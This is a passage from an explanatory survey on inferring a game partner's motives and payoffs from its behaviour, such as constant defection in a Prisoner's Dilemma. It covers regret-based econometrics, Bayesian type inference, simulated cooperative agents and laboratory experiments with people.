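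The level-1 estimates of where the drivers wanted to go also became correct by the end of that run. The experiment therefore shows that inferring beliefs helps explain a deadlock while it lasts, but it is weaker evidence that ignoring beliefs leaves a permanent error in the estimated objectives. The better fit of level-2 inference proves little by itself, because level-1 inference is the special case in which all the players hold the same beliefs, and a more flexible model can always fit at least as well if the search finds its best fit.

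The example game has the same limitation as the separated-cars example. If a selfish partner considers only the current round and never errs, its actions contain no information about its beliefs, so no method can recover those beliefs.

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) restricts the possible beliefs instead. A level-0 player is short-sighted, a level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0, and so on. The observer updates its probabilities for each player's level by Bayes' rule while it estimates the rewards. On real driving data, this explained the drivers' behaviour better than a method that decided in advance who leads and who follows. The restriction makes the problem manageable, but it is another assumption about how the partner chooses. The method also assumes that each player believes the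 others choose exactly as precisely as it does.

### Testing whether beliefs are correct

Economists can check players' beliefs without a theory of how players form them. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) call a player's beliefs biased if they differ from the actual probabilities of the other players' actions, given the information available. Their method needs an exclusion restriction, a variable that can change what a player expects of its rival without directly changing the player's own payoffs. If the player's behaviour changes with this variable, the change must come from its beliefs.

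Suppose, for example, that a sponsor pays the observer a bonus for cooperating, and the partner knows the size of the bonus. The observer cooperates in 10% of first rounds with no bonus, 50% with a small one and 90% with a large one. The partner again wants to match the observer, with β = 1. If it believes the observer cooperates with probability q, its log-odds of defecting are 1 − 2q.

| Bonus | Observer's actual cooperation rate | Partner's belief | Partner's log-odds of defecting | Partner's defection rate |
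|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Small | 50% | 20% | 0.6 | 65% |
| Large | 90% | 90% | −0.8 | 31% |

The observer can see every column except the partner's beliefs. If those beliefs were all correct, the small bonus would take the partner halfway from the first row to the last, so the log-odds would fall by 0.8. The log-odds actually fall by only 0.2, so the observer can reject the hypothesis that the beliefs are all correct without knowing either payoff gap.

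To find the two gaps, the observer must know the partner's beliefs at two values of the bonus, but not at any others. If it can assume that the beliefs are correct with no bonus and with a large one, it has two equations, which give gaps of −1 and 1. The log-odds of 0.6 in the middle row then imply a belief of 20%. Aguirregabiria and Magesan prove the general version for games in which players also plan ahead. The observer can't get the two known beliefs from the choices themselves. It could use a survey, for example, or assume that beliefs are correct in situations so familiar that a mistake is unlikely.

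The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study of competition between McDonald's and Burger King over numbers of stores in the United Kingdom, which found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Had the study assumed correct beliefs, it would have considerably underestimated how much competition between the chains mattered. A firm that misjudges its rival may respond only weakly to what the rival actually does, and an observer that assumes correct beliefs would mistake this for a lack of concern.

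Other work drops the assumption that the analyst knows what the players know. *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (Koh, 2022) allows for players who see more signals than the analyst assumes, and gets a set of possible payoffs instead of a single value. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's beliefs about its environment, so several predictions about how the agent would act in a changed environment may all be consistent with its past behaviour.

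### Replacing equilibrium with low regret

A partner that is still learning need not have correct beliefs or be in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that it learns reasonably well, which they define through regret. Suppose the partner took actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ while the observer took $o_1, \dots, o_n$. The partner's average regret is at most ε if, for every fixed alternative action a′,

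$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u(a_t, o_t) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u(a', o_t) - \varepsilon.$$

If the partner had used any single action throughout, and the observer's actions had stayed the same, the partner would have earned at most ε more per round. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee that ε shrinks as play goes on, whatever the other players do, so the observer doesn't need to know which algorithm the partner uses.

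The observer then treats the actions as known and the payoffs as unknown, and keeps every combination of payoffs and ε that satisfies the inequality. Nekipelov and colleagues call these combinations the rationalizable set.

They applied this to auctions for advertising space beside search results, where advertisers bid for clicks and an advertiser's value per click, v, is unknown. For each alternative bid, the auction records show how many clicks the advertiser would have gained or lost and how much its costs would have changed. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 2 more clicks per 100 auctions for an extra $3. An advertiser with no regret can't value a click at more than $1.50, or it would have done better with the higher bid. If a lower bid would have lost 2 clicks and saved $1, a click must be worth at least $0.50. Allowing regret of $0.20 per 100 auctions widens the range to between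 $0.40 and $1.60. The full method repeats this for every possible bid, then keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no value fits at that level of regret.

The data covered one week of bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing by nine accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For each listing (one advertisement with its own bid), Nekipelov and colleagues estimated the value as the one that gave the bids the least regret. This time they measured regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. That minimum regret was practically zero for about 30% of listings and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% for the rest. The average bid was around 60% of the estimated value.

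Nobody knows the advertisers' true values, so the 60% can't be checked. Choosing the value with the least regret also requires a stronger assumption than the set does, namely that each advertiser was doing as well as the data allow. This seems reasonable for listings with almost no regret, but less so for one whose smallest possible regret is 30%. Regret that large is also a sign that an equilibrium model would have been wrong for those listings.

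Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision only slightly in these auctions. Under comparable smoothness assumptions, the error of an earlier equilibrium method shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$ for $N$ sampled auctions, and the error in the rationalizable set is larger by a factor of only $(\log N)^{1/3}$.

### One hundred defections under low regret

In the example game, suppose again that the observer cooperates in all 100 rounds and the partner always defects. The partner earned T per round and would have earned R by always cooperating. The condition is therefore T ≥ R − ε, so the gap against cooperation, T − R, is at least −ε. The condition sets no upper limit on this gap and does not restrict P or S.

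To choose ε, the observer might assume that the partner learns about as well as Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives more probability to actions that would have earned higher payoffs in the past. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 5, Hedge keeps its expected average regret below $5\sqrt{\ln 2/(2n)}$, which is 0.29 after 100 rounds. The gap then lies between −0.29 and 5. After 10,000 rounds the lower end would rise to −0.03, but the upper end would stay at 5 because it comes only from the limits on the payoffs.

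The range is wide because the partner has only one alternative. An advertiser could have bid more or less than it did, so its bids give both upper and lower bounds on its value. A partner that always defects could only have defected less, so its choices bound the gap on one side only. Picking the gap with the smallest regret doesn't narrow the range either, since every gap from 0 to 5 gives zero regret.

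If the observer varies its actions, the set can become even less informative about each gap. With equal numbers of cooperations and defections, the condition limits only the average of the two gaps. A gap of −4 against cooperation would satisfy the condition if the gap against defection were 4. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) uses payments to learn the utilities of low-regret players, but it still can't recover any part of a player's utility that depends only on the other players' actions. The standard partner and the loner differed only in that part.

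The table compares what different assumptions imply after 100 defections against a cooperator. The true gap is 2.

| Assumption | Gaps that remain |
|---|---|
| Softmax rule, β = 1 | 3.2 to 6.8 |
| Softmax rule, β = 1 or β = 10 | 0.5 to 5.0 |
| Average regret at most 0.29, payoffs from 0 to 5 | −0.29 to 5 |
| Payoffs from 0 to 5, nothing about how the partner chooses | −5 to 5 |

The first two rows are 95% posterior intervals with the normal prior used earlier, and the others are sets without probabilities. Only the narrowest range excludes the true value. The low-regret range is safer, but it rules out little more than a strong preference for cooperating.

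A range this wide can still help with some decisions. If the observer offered 6 extra points for each cooperation, cooperating would earn the partner at least 1 point more than defecting for every gap in the set. A partner whose average regret stayed at or below 0.29 could then defect in at most 29% of rounds. The range doesn't show whether an offer of 3 points would be enough, though an accurate estimate of the gap would.

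The assumption that the partner has low regret can also be false, particularly in repeated games. Suppose the observer plays tit-for-tat and a patient partner with the standard payoffs cooperates for 100 rounds, earning 3 per round. The regret formula holds the observer's 100 cooperations fixed, so under the formula constant defection would have earned 5 per round and the partner's regret is 2. An observer that assumes regret of at most 0.29 concludes that the partner would gain at most 0.29 per round by defecting against a cooperator, which rules out the true gain of 2. But constant defection would have earned the partner only 1.04 per round, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated. The low-regret assumption suits an advertiser in a large market much better than a partner in a two-player game, because the advertiser's rivals hardly react to its bids.

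*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also infers the reward of an agent that is still learning. It makes weaker assumptions than earlier work on robots that assist a learning human, which treated the human as either noisily optimal or a greedy learner. That earlier work aimed only to help the human and didn't estimate the reward.

### Noisy and inconsistent equilibrium data

Sometimes the players are close to equilibrium but the record is imperfect, because of measurement errors or small mistakes. A common method looks for payoffs under which no player could gain by a slight change in its action. In technical terms, it fits the slopes of the players' utilities at the observed actions, using what mathematicians call a variational inequality. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, show that noise can ruin this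 method, and propose to minimise the players' possible gains instead. For observed actions $\hat x$ and candidate payoff parameters θ, their loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\left[U_i(x_i, \hat x_{-i};\theta) - U_i(\hat x;\theta)\right],$$

the total amount that players could gain if each switched alone to its best action. It is zero exactly when the observed actions are an equilibrium. If the utilities are weighted sums of known features, the loss has a single valley, so an algorithm can minimise it reliably. Each step requires only the best action for one player at a time, which is much easier than computing a whole equilibrium.

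The new loss is close to the regret of Nekipelov and colleagues but stricter, because it allows a different best action for each observation, while their condition compares the whole record with one fixed alternative. It also gives a single estimate instead of a set.

Feik and colleagues tested both methods on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms choose how much to sell in 7 markets. Each method learned from 20 observed equilibria per game and then predicted new ones. Without noise, both were nearly perfect. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the observed actions, the older method's errors rose sharply, while the new one's grew slowly. With noisy data, the older method got worse as it received more observations. It can fit contradictory observations by making the estimated utilities almost flat, so that hardly any action looks like a mistake, but flat utilities don't predict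 what players will do.

The advantage disappears when a player's utility is linear in its own action, because the two losses are then identical. This happens in the example game if the action is the probability of defecting. For a partner that always defects against a cooperator, the loss is zero for every positive gap. Feik and colleagues note that predictions can be perfect even when the parameters are wrong.

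## Simulations of agents that infer a partner's motives and act on them

In 2008 Steven Damer and Maria Gini built an agent that estimates how much its partner values the agent's payoff, and then values the partner's payoff accordingly. In their *Achieving Cooperation in a Minimally Constrained Environment*, two players play a long series of games with randomly drawn payoffs. No action is labeled "cooperate" and no game repeats, so neither player can use tit-for-tat. The agent knows the payoffs of every game but has to infer the partner's attitude, a number for how much the partner values the other player's payoff, like the weight w in earlier examples.

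The observer makes this estimate with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses (the particles) at the unknown number. After each move, the filter gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was probable, and it gradually replaces bad guesses with variants of good ones. Damer and Gini showed that this method can track the partner's attitude even while the partner is changing it.

Random games reveal more about w than a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does. Suppose a partner that never errs gives up 1 point so that the observer gains 4, and later refuses to give up 2 points for the same gain. Its w must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. A hundred rounds of the example game against a cooperator would show only whether w is above or below two thirds. The method assumes that the partner values its own points at face value, so it estimates one number rather than a payoff table.

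### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in 2025, replaced the continuous attitude with a short list of types. A selfish player values only its own payoff, and an altruist values everyone's payoff equally. The third type, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values a partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. With one partner, its utility is

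$$U = R_{\text{own}} + b\,R_{\text{partner}},$$

where b is the probability it gives to the partner being of its own type. It begins with b = 0.5, divides the rest equally among the other types, and updates by Bayes' rule after every action. It assumes that each player picks the action with the highest utility except for occasional random errors.

In an example game, one player can either give, in which case it loses 1 point and the other player gains 3, or keep. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives whenever 3b is more than 1, so it starts out generous. The table shows what it would infer from one decision by its partner, using the 2.5% error rate from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' main simulations.

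| Partner's decision | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gives | 66% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Keeps | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| Keeps, after the observer kept | 66% | 0.4% | 33% |

A single refusal is almost enough for the observer to conclude that a partner is selfish, unless the observer refused first. A reciprocator would then refuse too, so the refusal is no evidence for selfishness over reciprocity. The observer can therefore recognise retaliation, one of the rival explanations for constant defection, but only by working out what the partner believes about the observer.

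That could lead to an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by assuming that players who watched the same events know that they did, so each group of witnesses can share one set of beliefs. Players who perceive the events differently form different beliefs, but each still assumes that the others share its own. This mattered in simulations where everyone watched everyone but each pair met only once. Selfish players won the evolutionary competition there once players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions.

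The simulations checked the inferences against the players' true types. Across 1,000 trials of 20 interactions with each type, the observer's average beliefs moved towards the correct type. It often recognised selfish players after a few interactions, but took longer to tell altruists from reciprocators because both begin by cooperating. Watching third parties helped, since an altruist gives even to players known to be selfish.

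Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then simulated evolving populations in which players tended to copy those who earned more. In a population of ten playing randomly generated giving games, the selfish type did best when pairs met only once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when they met at least three times. With nine meetings, it remained the most common type as long as the error rate was below 30%.

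The Bayesian Reciprocator also played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against always-defect, tit-for-tat and several other fixed strategies. Always-defect won when games were very short or cooperation brought little benefit, but the Bayesian Reciprocator won under most other conditions. The fixed cooperative strategies broke down once the error rate exceeded 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator withstood two to three times that rate.

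This observer cannot infer an ever larger reward for a partner who always defects, because its selfish type has a fixed utility and its assumed error rate doesn't depend on how much utility the error loses. A hundred defections make it more certain that the partner is selfish, but don't change the size of any payoff. But it has no type for a spiteful partner or for the loner, who gains nothing from the observer's cooperation while defecting. It would have to classify each as one of the types it knows, and could become just as certain of that wrong classification.

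### Accurate predictions and no defence

The agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) estimate more about their partners but make less use of the estimates. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions both to reach outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. The agents play the example game. Each has a fixed concern for its partner, λ, between 0 and 1, and values an outcome at (1 − λ) times its own points plus λ times the partner's.

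The observer uses a particle filter to infer four numbers about its partner: a general bias towards cooperating (α), a tendency to reciprocate (ρ), a choice precision (β) and the partner's own concern ($\lambda_j$). Each particle predicts that the partner will cooperate with probability

$$P(C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \beta\,(\alpha + \rho f + 5\lambda_j - p - 1).$$

f is +1 if the observer cooperated on the last move the partner could have seen and −1 if it defected. p is the partner's estimate of how often the observer cooperates. Given the payoffs, $5\lambda_j - p - 1$ is the average advantage of cooperating over defecting for a partner with concern $\lambda_j$.

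The formula has the kind of identification problem described earlier, because the bias and the concern enter only through the sum $\alpha + 5\lambda_j$. A partner with a bias of 2 and no concern for the observer will behave exactly like one with no bias and a concern of 0.4, whatever the observer does. Any definite estimate of $\lambda_j$ therefore comes partly from the particles the observer started with.

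The reported estimates are consistent with this. The inferred bias settled at a strongly positive value when the partner's concern was 0.7 and at a negative value when it was 0.1, even though the partners' decision rule contained concern and no separate bias. Albarracin and colleagues report that the estimates became stable and their uncertainty shrank, but they do not compare the inferred concern with its true value. The earlier examples of wrong models showed that shrinking uncertainty is weak evidence of accuracy.

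The observer also decides how far to trust its particles by how well their predictions agree. When they disagree, it uses a simpler forecast based on the payoffs and past play. This protects it early on, when it has seen little, but is less effective against a wrong model, because particles built on the same false assumption can all give the same prediction.

An observer with a concern of 0.6 predicted an always-defect partner very accurately. In 100-round matches run with ten random seeds, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.001 (the average squared error of a probability forecast, so zero is perfect). The observer still earned 0.00 points per round, while its partner earned 5.00.

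The reason is the observer's values. If the observer expects the partner to defect, defecting gives both players 1 point, which the observer values at 1. Cooperating gives the observer nothing and the partner 5 points, which the observer values at 0.6 × 5 = 3. The observer therefore prefers to be exploited, and forecasting the partner's moves more accurately cannot change that preference.

Albarracin and colleagues also tested the reverse case, an observer that could fully infer its partner's motives but had no concern for its partner. Two such agents cooperated with each other in a negligible share of rounds, while two agents with a concern of 0.6 did so in 95% of them. Learning about the partner had its largest effect near the boundary between these outcomes. When an observer with a concern of 0.4 played a partner with a concern of 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%.

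Looking ahead could matter much more. Against tit-for-tat, an observer with a concern of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it considered only the current round and in 95% when it considered two. Its own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. The observer needed to learn only that the partner's strategy was to return cooperation, which doesn't require estimating the partner's payoffs.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest countering exploitation by making the observer's concern for its partner depend on the concern it infers in that partner, but they have not yet tried this. The Bayesian Reciprocator already does something similar with types. In Albarracin and colleagues' model, however, the observer's generosity would then depend on $\lambda_j$, which the observer cannot distinguish from the bias by watching actions. Making generosity depend on the partner's predicted cooperation would avoid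 that problem. Spite would remain hard to detect with either approach. When Albarracin and colleagues gave both players a negative weight on the other's points, mutual defection rose only from 99.9% of rounds to 100%.

### Deliberate defections and slips

A defection is weaker evidence about a partner's motives if the partner may have meant to cooperate. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, where each intended action flips to the other with probability ε. Their observer infers the partner's intention in each round and gradually learns how those intentions depend on what happened before, but it doesn't infer payoffs.

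Let p be the probability, before the observer sees the partner's action, that the partner intends to cooperate. If the partner then defects, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{meant to cooperate}) = \frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

With p = 0.954, this probability is 17% if the observer assumes 1% noise, 52% if it assumes 5%, and 84% if it assumes 20%. The assumed noise rate plays much the same role as the choice precision in the softmax rule, and an observer that sets it too high will mistake deliberate defections for accidents. In the experiments, the observer knew the true rate.

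An observer that considers several rounds at once can count the defections and ask how many it should put down to noise. Mahadew and Shock compare two hypotheses for a window of h rounds. Either the partner meant to cooperate in every round, with prior probability $p^h$, or it meant to defect in every round. The largest number of defections the observer should forgive is

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac12\left(h + \frac{\ln\frac{p^h}{1-p^h}}{\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\right)\right\rfloor,$$

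where the brackets mean rounding down. Take h = 5, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.954, the value the observers had learned after 500 rounds of play with copies of themselves. Then $p^5$ is 0.79, the odds are about 3.8 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.33. The denominator is ln 19 = 2.94. The formula gives half of 5.45, or about 2.7, so the observer should forgive two defections in five rounds and retaliate after three.

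| Noise ε | Learned p | $p^5$ | Defections forgiven in 5 rounds | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 25% |

Cooperation collapses in the last row because p has changed, even though the observer forgives as many defections as before. Each observer occasionally mistakes a slip for hostility and deliberately defects in return. Its partner correctly infers that this defection was deliberate and retaliates, and both learn to expect less cooperation. The resulting hostility is real, but it isn't evidence of greed, since the two agents are copies with the same payoffs throughout.

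The choice of hypotheses makes the rule too lenient. Two defections in five rounds could also come from a partner that meant to defect once and slipped once, or meant to defect twice. Suppose the partner decides each round separately, intending to cooperate with probability 0.954, and noise is 5%. The chance that it meant to cooperate in all five rounds is then 27% after two defections and 52% after one, so the observer should forgive one defection but not two. Mahadew and Shock consider such mixtures and conclude that they make no difference while cooperation lasts. But their comparison lists the simpler rule's threshold as 1, while their formula gives 2.

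The observer played 5,000 rounds at each noise level, with 30 repetitions, against a copy of itself, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Against tit-for-tat, it did better than an otherwise similar agent that took every action at face value, though their results converged at 25% noise. Against win-stay-lose-shift, both agents learned to exploit the partner once there was any noise, but the observer took longer to start.

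The observer's starting beliefs mattered most when the evidence was ambiguous. With 15% noise, copies that initially expected reciprocity cooperated in 71% of rounds, copies that started neutral in 26%, and copies that initially expected defection in 14%. With 5% noise, all three groups cooperated in between 79% and 89% of rounds.

Mahadew and Shock did not test a constant defector. Their rule should identify one quickly, because a partner that always intends to defect will show at least three defections in five rounds 99.9% of the time at 5% noise. They also don't report how often the inferred intentions matched the real ones, although a simulation records both. Their evidence that the inference works is indirect and consists of calculated error rates and the cooperation that followed.

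### Using one's own rewards as the estimate

An observer could estimate what it would have earned in the partner's place instead of inferring motives from the partner's choices. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent has a neural network that learns to predict the agent's own reward from what it saw, what it did and what happened next. The agent then applies the same network to the other agents' experiences. During training it can see their observations and actions but not their rewards.

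This avoids any assumption about how well the partner chooses, so constant defection cannot inflate the estimate, but the partner's choices cannot correct it either. An observer with the standard payoffs will credit the loner with 3 points for every round of mutual cooperation, when the loner actually loses 1, and will still do so after the loner has defected for a thousand rounds.

Each agent uses its estimates in a social preference, such as wanting the others to do well or disliking unequal outcomes. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding this preference to the agent's reward and, separately, using the estimates to decide which of the agent's actions training should reinforce. In all but one of the experiments, every agent earned the same reward for the same event, so an agent's own rewards were a valid guide to the others'.

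In the Escape Room game, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever and earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough agents pull the lever at the same time. Agents with no social preference never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. With five agents, the best self-referenced versions reached the maximum group total of 17, as did agents that could see the others' true rewards.

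In Clean Up, some agents must clean a river, which earns them nothing, so that apples grow for everyone. The agents that saw true rewards and wanted the others to do well collected the most apples, about 1,530 in total, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Self-referenced agents that disliked inequality collected about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

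They also did better than inequality-averse agents that saw the true rewards, but the two differed in more than their access to rewards. The successful self-referenced version also looked ahead to what each agent could expect to earn next. The version with true rewards judged an agent only by what it had already earned, so an agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning. The result therefore doesn't show that guessing rewards is better than knowing them.

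In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that more can grow, using the true rewards gave the highest total. Mohamed and colleagues say their estimates were weakest in this game. One reason is that an agent loses 50 points when hit by another's beam but gains only 1 for an apple, so the rare hits dominated what the network learned.

In the test with different rewards, two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 points and the other three at 1, so each agent's estimates were wrong by a factor of two for some of its partners. The self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly and left the poorest agent better off than agents that had the same kind of social preference but saw true rewards, with a similar group total. But no type of agent, including those that saw true rewards, took account of who valued apples more. The agents that valued apples at 2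 points ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high.

This is a mild test of a false estimate. Everyone still liked apples, so an agent that helped the others get them was helping, even if its estimate of the benefit was wrong. An agent that disliked apples, or earned its reward from something the observer had never experienced, would be a much harder case. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle rewards that come from different events. They suggest using the observer's own rewards as a prior and correcting it by inverse reinforcement learning. They did not include partners that always defect.

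### Testing for cooperation without inferring rewards

Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché introduced learning tit-for-tat in 2020 in *Towards Cooperation in Learning Games*. Each agent learns to maximise a welfare function, such as the sum of both players' payoffs, and checks only whether its partner is learning to do the same. The agent uses its partner's payoffs as an input to this calculation, so it doesn't have to infer them.

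The observer checks whether the cooperative learning procedure explains the partner's actions about as well as a flexible model that the observer fits to those actions. If it does, the observer keeps cooperating. Otherwise, it punishes the partner.

A constant defector clearly fails this test. Suppose a cooperative learner would by now defect in only 5% of rounds. The probability that it would defect ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, while the flexible model can fit those ten defections almost perfectly. Clifton and Riché report that in two social dilemmas their agents cooperated with copies of themselves, punished learning algorithms that defected, and largely avoided being exploited by them.

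The observer never has to decide whether the partner is greedy, spiteful or running a fixed script, so it avoids the errors described in the previous sections. But it also learns nothing that would help it find an offer the partner might accept. It could even punish a well-meaning partner that has a different idea of a fair outcome.

The test still depends on an assumed choice rule. The agents choose by softmax, and Clifton and Riché warn in a footnote that a low temperature (high choice precision) magnifies small differences in value and may cause the test to detect defection that did not occur.

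Suppose two actions are almost equally good for a cooperative learner. The observer calculates that the first is better by 0.05, but the partner, after slightly different experiences, calculates that the second is better by the same amount. At a temperature of 1, the observer expects the second action 49% of the time, so it wouldn't notice the disagreement. At a temperature of 0.01, it expects the second action only 0.7% of the time, while the partner chooses it 99.3% of the time. Three such choices would have a probability of about 3 in 10 million under the observer's model of a cooperative learner, and the observer would conclude that a cooperative partner had defected. An observer can therefore go wrong in this test by assuming high precision, whereas the observer that exaggerated the constant defector's reward assumed too low a precision.

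### Partners outside the observer's model

In a simulation, unlike in field data such as the Bing auctions, the designer knows the partner's real motives and can check the estimates against them. Of the 2025 and 2026 systems above, only the Bayesian Reciprocator clearly had its inferred motives checked this way, and its partners all came from its own list of types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, the list contained every rival strategy. Recognising a partner under those conditions shows that the calculation works and how much data it needs, but not whether the list is a good one.

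A partner that isn't on the list can exploit the Bayesian Reciprocator for a long time. In the giving game above, suppose the two players take turns deciding, and the partner gives five times and then always keeps. With an error rate of 2.5%, each gift multiplies the odds of a reciprocator against a selfish player by 78, and each refusal divides them by 78. The observer assumes that types never change, so it treats the first refusals as errors and continues to give until the sixth. If the partner had given fifty times, the observer would continue until the fifty-first refusal.

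Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot fake the signal of behaving like a Bayesian Reciprocator without becoming one. That is true of a player who keeps behaving that way, but this partner needs to do so only for a while. Damer and Gini's observer would probably detect the switch sooner, because its particle filter allows for attitudes that change.

The observer's payoff is also a poor measure of how accurate its estimates are. Albarracin and colleagues' observer predicted the constant defector almost perfectly and earned nothing, while the Clean Up agents with different tastes cooperated even though some of their estimates were wrong by a factor of two. A designer would have to compare the estimated motives with the true ones to learn whether an observer has understood its partner, and include partners whose motives the observer's model cannot express.

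## What experiments with people show

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the money payoffs, so if a player always defects, researchers can compare the payoffs an observer would infer with the ones on the player's screen.

### Playing against a known program

Someone who defects against another person may simply distrust them. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that explanation by having people play a computer program whose strategy they knew. The program cooperated until the person first defected, then defected for the rest of the game. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule, and before each choice the screen showed what the program was about to do.

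Players earned 75 points each for mutual cooperation and 30 each for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 120 and a lone cooperator 15. Subtracting 7.5 and dividing by 22.5 turns these into 3, 1, 5 and one third, so this is almost the example game. After each round the game continued with a known probability, which serves as the discount factor δ. Cooperating throughout earned more on average than defecting throughout only if δ was above 0.5, as in the example game. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ.

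| | Students, online | Online workers | Students, in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Range of δ | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.85 |
| Games in which cooperation paid | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| First-round cooperation at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Defected throughout, in games where cooperation paid | about 13% | about 12% | about 16% |
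| Cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 60% |

Only two of the 249 people in the two online samples, one student and one worker, defected in every round of all 24 games. Defecting throughout a single game was far more common. The percentages in the table are derived from the shares that Duffy and colleagues report for all 24 games, and they include games that ended after one round, where a single defection counts as defecting throughout. So when an observer watches only one game and sees a player defect throughout, that player usually does not defect throughout all the others.

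### What an observer would infer

Suppose an observer sees someone defect in the first round at δ = 0.85 and assumes that this person understands the game and never errs. As in the earlier calculation for a patient partner, (T − R)/(T − P) must then be above δ. If the observer holds R at 75 and P at 30, it concludes that T is above 330 points, although the value shown on the screen was 120. About 22% of first-round choices at this δ would lead to this conclusion. The two people who always defected played at values of δ up to 0.7, from which the observer would infer a T above 180.

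The same observer would misjudge cooperative players in the other direction. At δ = 0.4, where defecting paid more, over half the participants in both online samples cooperated in the first round. To explain this, the observer would have to infer a T of at most 105, as though the participants felt slightly guilty about exploiting a computer program. Cooperating after having defected is even harder to explain, because the program was certain to defect from then on, so each such choice gave up 15 points and gained nothing later.

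Allowing for errors with a softmax rule doesn't solve the problem. In the laboratory sessions, 15.4% of first-round choices at δ = 0.1 were cooperative, although cooperating lost 40 points on average. If the observer treats the group as one softmax chooser and knows the payoffs, it gets a choice precision β of 0.043 per point. At δ = 0.85 cooperating gained 210 points on average, so the same β predicts cooperation in more than 99.9% of games, but the actual rate was 78%. An observer that trusted its β would infer from this rate that the advantage of cooperating was only 29 points. It could then lower its estimate of R from 75 to 48 and conclude that these people placed little value on mutual cooperation.

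Duffy and colleagues explain the weak response by inattention. In their model, each person combines a noisy reading of the game's payoffs with a default formed in similar situations outside the laboratory, and relies more on the default when the reading is noisier. Consistent with this model, among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking, those who called themselves patient cooperated more, though the link was only marginally significant among the online workers. People who scored high showed no such link. An observer whose model leaves out these defaults will mistake them for payoffs in the game.

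In each sample, between 69% and 78% of players also cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game at least once. Duffy and colleagues think that many of them were trying to guess the last round, in the mistaken belief that a long game was due to end. One student cooperated for five rounds at δ = 0.85 and then defected for the remaining ten. After the first defection the program would never cooperate again, so the other nine were correct replies. An observer that saw only the last ten rounds would see constant defection, which resulted from one bad guess about when the game would end.

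### Money and other rewards

These estimates are wrong about the money, but they might still be right about the players' rewards, because people also value things other than money. Players didn't have to worry about the program's earnings, but they might have enjoyed outscoring it. The stakes were low enough for that enjoyment to matter. A point was worth one cent and only one game in four counted for payment, so the 60 points between a T of 120 and one of 180 were worth 15 cents on average. Anyone who valued exploiting the program at more than 15 cents had a good reason to defect at δ = 0.7.

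Some evidence suggests that constant defection was often a mistake rather than a preference. In the laboratory sessions, the share of all games in which people defected throughout, even though cooperating would have earned them more, fell from 13% in the first half to 8% in the second. There is no particular reason to expect a taste for defecting to fade with practice. But in the online samples the share stayed at 4% to 5%, so this evidence is weak.

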